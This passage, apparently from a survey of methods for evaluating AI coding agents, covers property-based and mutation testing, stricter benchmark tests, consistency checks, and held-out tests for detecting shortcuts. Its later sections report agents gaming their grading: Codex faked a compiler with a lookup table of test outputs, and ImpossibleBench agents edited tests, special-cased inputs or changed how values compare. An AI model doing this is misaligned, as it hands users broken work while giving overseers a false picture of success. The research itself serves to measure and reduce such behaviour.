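def test_round_trip(seconds):
    assert parse_duration(format_duration(seconds)) == seconds
```

The `@given` line describes the inputs to generate, and Hypothesis draws 100 of them by default. This test fails even on a correct parser. One second becomes "0h0m", which the parser reads as 0, because the notation has no way to write seconds. The test is at fault here, so the tester changes the generator to produce whole minutes only:

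```python
@given(st.integers(0, 100_000).map(lambda minutes: minutes * 60))
```

Suppose an agent had written the scanning version with the pattern `(\d{1,2})([hm])`, which reads at most two digits before each unit. The three original tests still pass. The property fails on an input such as 1,234,560 seconds, or "342h56m", because the scan skips the 3 and reads 42 hours. Hypothesis then shrinks the failing input by trying simpler values and keeping those that still fail, until it reaches 360,000 seconds, or "100h0m". Every smaller value passes, so the fault begins at 100 hours, a boundary the description doesn't mention.

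The test would have missed the fault if the generator had only produced durations up to 24 hours. The rule also doesn't cover malformed text such as "-5m" or an empty string, because `format_duration` never produces it. Testing that text requires a second property, for example that the parser raises a `ValueError` for it. The rule also misses mistakes that both functions share. If both treated an hour as 50 minutes, every round trip would succeed.

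### Agents as writers of property-based tests

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, which is one reason few programmers do it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 instead. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, proposed properties, wrote and ran the tests, and reconsidered each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports.

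Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the 984 bug reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. They drew the 50 from the 80% that a language model had rated highest, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably lower. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a later rating scale, 18 were valid. One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, a numerical library, that should never return negative numbers but sometimes did because of rounding. The maintainers merged a fix.

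The main difficulty was telling a bug from a design choice. The agent reported that a date library's Easter function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function can use a different calendar. The reviewers also often disagreed. Their agreement before discussion was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A follow-up, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), relied on developers to decide whether the reported bugs were real. It applied the same agent prompt, now with Claude Opus 5, to ten large programs, including compilers and databases. The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Developers have confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the other 68 are pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had also been reported by others.

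The low rejection rate depends on filtering. In a sample of 30 raw test failures, only nine were real bugs. A language model discarded false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. The 2% rejection rate and the 44% that Maaz and colleagues judged invalid therefore come from different stages.

One confirmed bug is a typical edge case. The database ArangoDB has a function that replaces one piece of text with another, and the agent's rule was that its output must match that of Python's equivalent. It did, except when the text to search was empty, where ArangoDB returned null and a warning instead of an empty string. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed this bug and most of the others, since only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. Fuzzers are still better at finding crashes. On two compilers, a specialised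 fuzzer found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common.

An agent's bug reports on real software do not show which bugs it missed, so *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The bugs were chosen so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. Models told to write property-based tests found 42.1% to 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but with an open-ended prompt it stopped after finding one bug in each problem. An agent's report of no bugs is therefore weak evidence that code handles edge cases, unless the agent was told to test the whole specification.

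### Mutation testing

Planting faults can also measure how thorough an existing set of tests is. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Each changed copy is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails. (Fuzzers also use the word mutation, but they change the inputs and leave the program alone.) Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them. The mutation score leaves these equivalent mutants out:

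mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Take a scanning parser that raises the proper error:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"(\d+[hm])+", text):
        raise ValueError(text)
    total = 0
    for number, unit in re.findall(r"(\d+)([hm])", text):
        total += int(number) * {"h": 3600, "m": 60}[unit]
    return total
```

Here are five mutants and the effect of the three original tests on them:

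| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `3600` becomes `3601` | killed |
| `total +=` becomes `total =` | killed |
| the check and its error are deleted | survives |
| `fullmatch` becomes `match`, which ignores anything after a valid beginning | survives |
| `\d+` becomes `\d*` in the second pattern, so that a unit needs no number | equivalent |

The last change has no effect because the check has already rejected any unit without a number, so it is excluded from the score, which is 2 / (5 − 1) = 50%. Testing that "-5m" raises a `ValueError` kills the mutant that removes the check and raises the score to 75%. Adding a test on "5m!" kills the `match` mutant and raises it to 100%. The surviving mutants thus show which edge cases the tests lack.

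If nobody had recognised the equivalent mutant, the highest possible score would have been 80%. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so people or language models have to judge the doubtful ones. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) also excludes duplicates, since several mutants with the same behaviour would count one weakness several times. The score directly measures the tests, not the code, but it can be used to grade the tests that an agent submits with its patch. How well it predicts whether tests will detect real faults has to be determined empirically.

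### How added tests changed benchmark results

If a benchmark's tests omit edge cases, its scores are too high. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure by how much, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. The paper's tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per task and then altered them as a fuzzer would, by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It compared each model's output with that of a reference solution. The added inputs raised the average to 764 tests per task, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model that had scored below ChatGPT on the original tests, scored above it on the expanded set.

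Most of those tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also built smaller sets, and found that past failures were the best guide to which edge cases mattered. On tests chosen because they had caught wrong answers from other models, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, within 2.5 points of its score on the full set, with an average of 13.8 tests per task instead of 764. It scored 82.9% on tests chosen to kill the same mutants as the full set and 86.0% on tests chosen to preserve branch coverage.

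Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, extended the idea to whole repositories. In one SWE-bench task, the agent must make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both the *x* and *y* data. Their tool, also called UTBoost, added a case with values missing only from *x*, and an agent's patch that had passed the original test crashed on it. They reclassified 345 patches from passing to failing, 169 for SWE-bench Verified and 176 for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Some of these changes came from repairing the program that reads the test logs, which had misread the names of many tests. The new tests alone caught 92 of the patches for Verified and 170 for Lite.

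SWE-ABS, the 2026 project, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, whereas UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of them. Much of SWE-ABS's strictness came from a form of mutation testing, in which a language model wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that still passed, and then wrote tests to catch them. Adding tests for lines that no test had reached raised the number of tasks on which at least one agent's patch failed from 190 to 198, and mutation testing then raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that about half had faults related to edge cases. Of the 100, 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but overlooked others, 14 had type, boundary or off-by-one errors, and 47 had wrong logic.

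The newest project of this kind, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests each patch individually. An agent compares every passing patch with the task description, looks for requirements the patch might violate, and writes tests for them. *TestJack* rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches across five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. One task was to let users of a scripting language assign values to a list in reverse order. The official tests always took the values from a separate list, but the patch failed when they came from the list itself, as in `a[::-1] = a`. For `[1, 2, 3]`, its loop would overwrite the 3 before reading it and produce `[1, 2, 1]` instead of `[3, 2, 1]`.

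| Added tests | Benchmark | Solutions reclassified as wrong | Effect on scores or rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (2023) | HumanEval | varies by model | GPT-4: 88.4% → 76.2% |
| UTBoost (2025) | SWE-bench Lite | 176 | 18 of 44 ranks changed |
| UTBoost (2025) | SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 11 of 45 ranks changed |
| SWE-ABS (2026) | SWE-bench Verified | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | all 30 ranks changed; average score down 14.6 points |
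| TestJack (2026) | five benchmarks | 1,545 of 4,487 (34.4%) | overall resolve rate: 50.6% → 33.2% |

TestJack covers other benchmarks and searches harder for faults in each patch, so its higher share doesn't show that newer agents are more careless. Changes in ranking are a poor measure of how serious the faults are. UTBoost's 105 rejections lowered the scores of the 30 leading agents by an average of only 0.7 points, yet 24 of those agents changed rank because their scores were so close.

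### When nobody specified the edge case

All these corrections assume that the added tests are fair. Tests for unusual inputs are more likely than most to be unfair, because the task description often doesn't specify what should happen. For example, one Django task is to stop a date-selection form from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The benchmark's test requires the result to be exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that instead returned the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

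The usual safeguard is to discard any added test that the reference patch fails. This removes tests with plainly wrong expectations, but it works only if the reference is right. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, five of which mishandled edge cases such as an empty list. The safeguard also doesn't catch tests that are too closely tied to the reference patch, since the reference passes them.

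Researchers have added further checks for that problem. For 83 of its tasks, EvalPlus uses written conditions such as "*n* must be positive" to discard inputs that the function was not meant to accept. SWE-ABS has language models write alternative patches that the models judge equivalent to the reference, and loosens any test that rejects one. In TestJack, a second agent reviews each test against the task description, without using the reference patch to decide what the task requires. This agent has to make the same distinction as FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria, between requirements a programmer could infer and those nobody could know.

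Such checks still miss some unfair tests. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 SWE-ABS tasks by hand, found tests tied to the reference patch in 53, and corrected them. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of valid patches rejected. The effect on patches could be larger. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, so the corrected tasks account for 23% of all rejections but only 11% of the benchmark. They may be harder to solve, or some of their tests may still be too strict. Excluding them gives a more cautious estimate that at least 15% of the passing patches were wrong.

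In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for the opposite error, where tests reject a correct patch. Two LLM judges read each task's description and tests and flagged the task if a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. Among tasks already checked for overly strict tests, the judges flagged 89% of those that had them and 4% of those that didn't. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

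A language model then loosened the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because looser tests also accept more incorrect code. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosening had removed a fair test of an edge case.

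If every newly passing patch were correct, the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified would gain a median of 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points. The stricter tests in SWE-ABS lowered the scores of its 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points. The two corrections would partly cancel, so applying only the stricter tests probably makes agents look worse than they are.

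## Does the software behave consistently?

An edge-case test needs an expected answer, which task descriptions often don't specify. Consistency checks avoid this problem by comparing one result with another. Researchers measure three kinds of consistency, but some of the measurements describe the agent that wrote the software rather than the software itself.

| What should agree | Measure | What it describes |
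|---|---|---|
| The patched program and the reference patch or earlier version | Share of patches whose output differs on some input | The software |
| Repeated runs of an agent on one task | pass@k and pass^k | The agent |
| Results before and after a change that should not matter | Mismatched outputs, or the change in resolve rate | The software if the program's input changes, the agent if the request or codebase does |

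### Comparing a patch with another version

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. When an agent has only reorganised code, the new version should give the same output as the old one for every input. A bug fix has to change the output for inputs that trigger the bug, so it is usually better to compare the agent's version with the reference patch.

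Here are the scanning and branching versions of the duration parser on four inputs:

| Input | Scanning version | Branching version |
|---|---|---|
| "90m" | 5400 | 5400 |
| "-5m" | 300 | `ValueError` |
| "30m1h" | 5400 | `ValueError` |
| "1h90m" | 9000 | 9000 |

The difference on "-5m" reveals a fault in the scanning version, but the difference on "30m1h" may not be a fault in either version, because nobody specified whether hours must come first. The two versions can also agree and both be wrong. Both accept "1h90m", so if the project wanted to reject it, the comparison would miss the fault.

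*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared 877 patches from three agents with the reference patches. All 877 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. The researchers therefore first ran each project's other tests, which exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%).

They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write new tests. PatchDiff runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. For up to ten of those functions, it gives the model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It runs each new test 20 times on each patch and keeps only the tests that pass every time on one patch and fail at least once on the other.

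PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates whenever a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off. The reference patch corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check when evaluation was off, which stopped the false errors but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point, and only the reference version raised the error.

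However, a patch that behaves differently from the reference version is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the relevant behaviour. One of these undecided patches fixed a bug that stopped users from saving figures in the plotting library Matplotlib. When a user reloaded a figure, the reference version restored access to the figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the agent's version left the canvas empty.

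Using both checks, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' resolve rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in their abstract). The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Yu and colleagues found a share between these two figures, about 20%, with SWE-ABS, although they tested other agents.

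The agents more often changed too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 patches, behaviour differed because only the agent had changed it, and in four because only the reference patch had. Thirteen of the 21 added handling for special inputs or extra safety checks, and Patel and colleagues linked altered input checks to failures by later agents.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, compared new code with the earlier version instead. They asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, ran the old and new code on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs, and counted any mismatch as a change in behaviour. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites changed behaviour. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 rewrites that did, or about 22%. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old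 and could not run the code, so current agents probably change behaviour less often. But the share of changes missed depends largely on the tests, which come from widely used benchmarks.

### Repeated runs of the same agent

An agent that gets the same task twice may solve it once and fail once. Two measures describe this. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

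pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent run, the chance that eight runs all succeed (pass^8) is only 43% (0.9⁸), while at least one is almost certain to succeed (pass@8). pass^k matters more to a team that relies on every run, while pass@k matters to one that can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest.

An agent with a 90% resolve rate can have a pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if the agent has the same 90% chance of solving every task, and 90% if it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Running each task only once can't distinguish these cases.

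Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, therefore ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two agent programs and two settings for randomness, which made 60,000 runs. For a task with *c* successes in *m* runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

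where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%, and pass@5 is 100%, because any five of the runs include a success. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

One agent, running on the model DeepSWE-preview, resolved 34.4% of tasks on average. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so five attempts would all succeed on 15.5% of the tasks, all fail on 47.1%, and give mixed results on 37.4%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being resolved, pass^5 would be only 0.5%, so the agent's reliable successes came from a group of easy tasks.

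Total scores vary less because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. Even so, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With typical variation, detecting a true improvement of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes about 36. Many papers report gains of this size from a single run.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of one), did not remove the variation. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change a token. On one Django task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens before their wording diverged. One then searched a single file and the other a whole folder, and only the second produced a working patch. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports similar instability in web development, where 113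 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail from one run to the next at temperature 0.

Stronger models than these are still inconsistent on hard tasks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing issues, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), the agent Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 operations research tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three. Some models are more consistent than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), which has agents build and extend web applications, found a standard deviation between runs of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, though these figures are rough because each model had only three runs.

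pass^k also mixes consistency with ability, since an agent that fails every time scores zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two by averaging

(2*p* − 1)²

over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues combined this with other measures of reliability and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models. They tested general-purpose agents, so the result may not carry over to coding.

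Success rates also don't measure how good each program is. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored the results on a million flights that the agents had not seen. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs were therefore unreliable, putting the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. But keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the task's rules, raised the median score by 0.0081.

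Variation between an agent's attempts at a task doesn't change how an already merged patch behaves, but it does affect what the team can expect from the next task. Pass^k counts two passing patches as agreeing, even though they may handle untested inputs differently. *AfterVibe* (2026) compared the text of repeated solutions and found that pairs in which both passed were the most alike, at 0.888 on a scale where 1 means identical. Similar text is weak evidence of similar behaviour, because an edit as small as changing `>` to `>=` can change what the code does. Differential testing between an agent's own patches would measure differences in behaviour directly.

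### Changes that should not matter

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs. For the duration parser, replacing "1h30m" with "90m" must leave the result unchanged. The tester can check this without knowing that the result should be 5400. The lookup version fails because it crashes on "90m". The check would also catch a parser that treats an hour as 50 minutes. The round-trip test in the previous section misses that mistake if the formatting function shares it.

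Researchers test agents the same way, by rewording the request or rewriting the codebase without changing what it does. An agent could reasonably write a different patch each time, so they compare resolve rates instead of patches. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, divide the success rate on reworded tasks by the rate on the originals, capping the result at 1.

If an agent runs only once on each version of a codebase, a drop in performance could be ordinary variation between runs. For *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original codebase and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Across 54 tasks, four models and two agent programs, this came to 17,280 runs. The rewrites included swapping the branches of an `if`, renaming local variables, and adding code that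 never runs. To check that the rewrites preserved behaviour, they used differential testing on three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test's outcome changed.

The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, and the average change across all 16 was a drop of about two points. Six of the drops were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with one agent program and 5.2 with the other.

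Some of these changes could mislead a human programmer as well as an AI agent. They added unused text or functions containing words from the issue, and in one run these decoys misled Claude Opus 4.5 when it searched for the relevant code.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made broader changes to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the fixes. The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, averaged over three altered versions of each task.

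| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Renaming | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordering | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Rewording had no statistically significant effect. Renaming had the largest negative effect and also made the work longer. With all four changes, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 on one Django task, but submitted the same patch.

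Chen and colleagues conclude that the models partly rely on names they remember from training. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.4 mini solved 19 of 110 tasks newer than the model (17.27%), both with and without the changes. With so few solved tasks, a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which ordinary variation could hide. Some new names may also have been less informative. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`, which doesn't indicate that the class handles database queries. If memory is the main cause of the lower scores, the scores after renaming better indicate how these agents would perform on a company's private code, which the models have never seen.

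## Can tests the agent never saw expose shortcuts?

An agent that remembers a project's names may do worse on code it has never seen, but it still tries to do the task, whereas an agent that takes a shortcut does not. The simplest shortcut is special-casing, as in the lookup version of the duration parser. Another is a stub that looks complete, a function with the right name, parameters and documentation that returns a fixed or empty value instead of doing the work. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes a related case from Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4 gave a superficially reasonable answer to a theorem-proving problem it had already judged impossible.

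Other shortcuts interfere with the grading. An agent can delete a failing test, weaken it, or change the answer it expects. It can also change how the program compares values, so that a wrong result counts as equal to the right one. An agent with access to the internet or the project's history can copy an existing solution, in which case the code is correct but isn't evidence that the agent could have written it.

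Visible tests encourage shortcuts because a shortcut can pass them just as a real fix does, often with less work. If a developer runs several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, a shortcut that passes every test will be chosen over a real fix that is nearly finished. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a model's tendency to take shortcuts over many tasks, because it trains the model to repeat whatever earned a high score.

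### SpecBench: single features and combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests to look for shortcuts in 30 programs, all much larger than the duration parser. The reference versions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each program, the agent gets a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and visible tests that it can run any number of times. Each visible test covers one feature, and the held-out tests combine those features.

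In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows, and filtering the groups. A held-out test might run a query that needs all three:

```sql
SELECT departments.city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

This counts the employees in each city and keeps the cities with more than ten. The measure is

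gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: Codex on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode on several other models. They paired each agent with three ways of searching for a better program, such as refining a single version or branching out from the best one so far. Scores on the tests the agents could see were close to 100% in most settings. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, whichever search method it used. Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had some gap.

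Gaps were also larger on longer programs. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although the fit is loose (*R*² = 0.21). In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues give the figure as 28 points and describe it as growth in the gap generally, rather than in the 90th percentile.

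The longest programs are about nine times as long as the shortest, but their tasks have almost the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 compared with 53. An agent writing a long program therefore has far fewer tests per feature to guide it, and this alone could widen the gap.

The clearest shortcut came from Codex on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method discarded this compiler because the table scored higher.

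### What a gap can mean

That table is clearly not an honest attempt, but most gaps are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". They reason that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a genuine implementation should pass them too. Each task also has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, which shows that a complete solution is possible, but an honest agent could still write an incomplete one.

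Suppose an agent takes no shortcuts and passes every visible test, but each feature has an independent 5% chance of failing when combined with others. A held-out test that combines *k* features then passes with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the expected gap is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

or 19 points for four features and 34 for eight. Larger programs have more features to combine, so honest mistakes would also produce gaps that grow with length.

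Several of Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that agents tried and failed rather than taking shortcuts. In one experiment, they added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had been ignoring combinations because nothing tested them, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change is about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are hard to get right.

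Zhao and colleagues also sorted the generated programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. They say this was not deliberate reward hacking, although the 65-point gap between the two pass rates is counted as reward hacking.

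Their last check used a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier, under human supervision and without SpecBench's tests. The compiler could not have over-fitted to the visible tests, but it still scored 14.5 points higher on them than on the held-out tests (97.8% against 83.3%). Almost all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Without those tests, the gap would have been about zero, so its size depended on how many tests of each kind the held-out set contained. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the tests that the compiler's developers had used, which contained only valid programs. Failing to reject invalid programs is a real weakness in the compiler, but an oversight explains it as well as a shortcut does.

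An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, has a similar problem. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers counted an attempt as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up full model training. By this definition, 73.8% of attempts were reward hacking. But if a program takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, and ordinary variation in timing could hide the gain.

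The gap between visible and hidden test scores still shows how far visible scores overstate what the program can do, which helps anyone deciding whether to trust a passing test report. Researchers need further evidence to count shortcuts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as cheating only if a monitor finds that the code copies values from the visible tests or returns hardcoded answers. It then divides the number of cheating solutions by the number that passed the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass any of them would otherwise appear never to cheat.

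Another option is to keep the tests the same and change the evaluator. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that scores each submission on the same test cases with a lenient evaluator and a strict one, so harder tests can't explain a difference between the two pass rates. This design is suited to detecting tricks that exploit the evaluator, but a program that had memorised the answers to those test cases could pass under both.

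### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid the problem of honest failure by making honest success impossible. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing tasks so that they contradict the task description. For the duration parser, the change might look like this:

```python
assert parse_duration("2h") == 7200   # original test
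assert parse_duration("2h") == 7201   # altered test
```

The "one-off" version of a task replaces the original test with the altered one, while the "conflicting" version keeps both. An agent can pass the one-off version by special-casing "2h". No ordinary function returns two different numbers for the same input, so an agent has to do something else to pass the conflicting version, such as editing the tests or changing how values are compared.

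Zhong and colleagues made both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on the original human patch and on an empty patch, and discarded any version whose tests either patch passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

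The agents could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten submissions, with feedback on each failure. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description. The cheating rate is the share of these tasks that an agent passes.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. The agents cheated much less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed three of the one-off versions (2.9%). They cheated more on SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty wasn't the main reason they cheated.

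Cheating methods differed by developer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, changed how values compare, and wrote functions that gave a different answer when called again.

### Instructions, test access and a way to stop

Small changes in the instructions could greatly change how often the models cheated. On the conflicting contest problems, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so an agent that passed the tests was partly following instructions. But the rates stayed above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed the demand to pass all tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter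 instructions helped less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored most of the lost performance, though they could still take other shortcuts. SWE-bench normally hides its fail-to-pass tests, so GPT-5's 76% doesn't mean that three-quarters of its ordinary passes are shortcuts.

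In the main experiment, an agent that stopped and explained the problem still had to use up its turns while the tests kept failing. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore depended on the lack of an accepted way to give up.

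Zhong and colleagues count every pass as a shortcut, which is almost always safe but can overstate the rate of cheating. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many real tests that require things the description never mentions, so an agent might reasonably trust a test over the description. In one altered Django task, the agent had to replace an outdated database option, but the test required the old option to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. The rate can also be too low, because it leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed.

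### Impossible tasks in system cards

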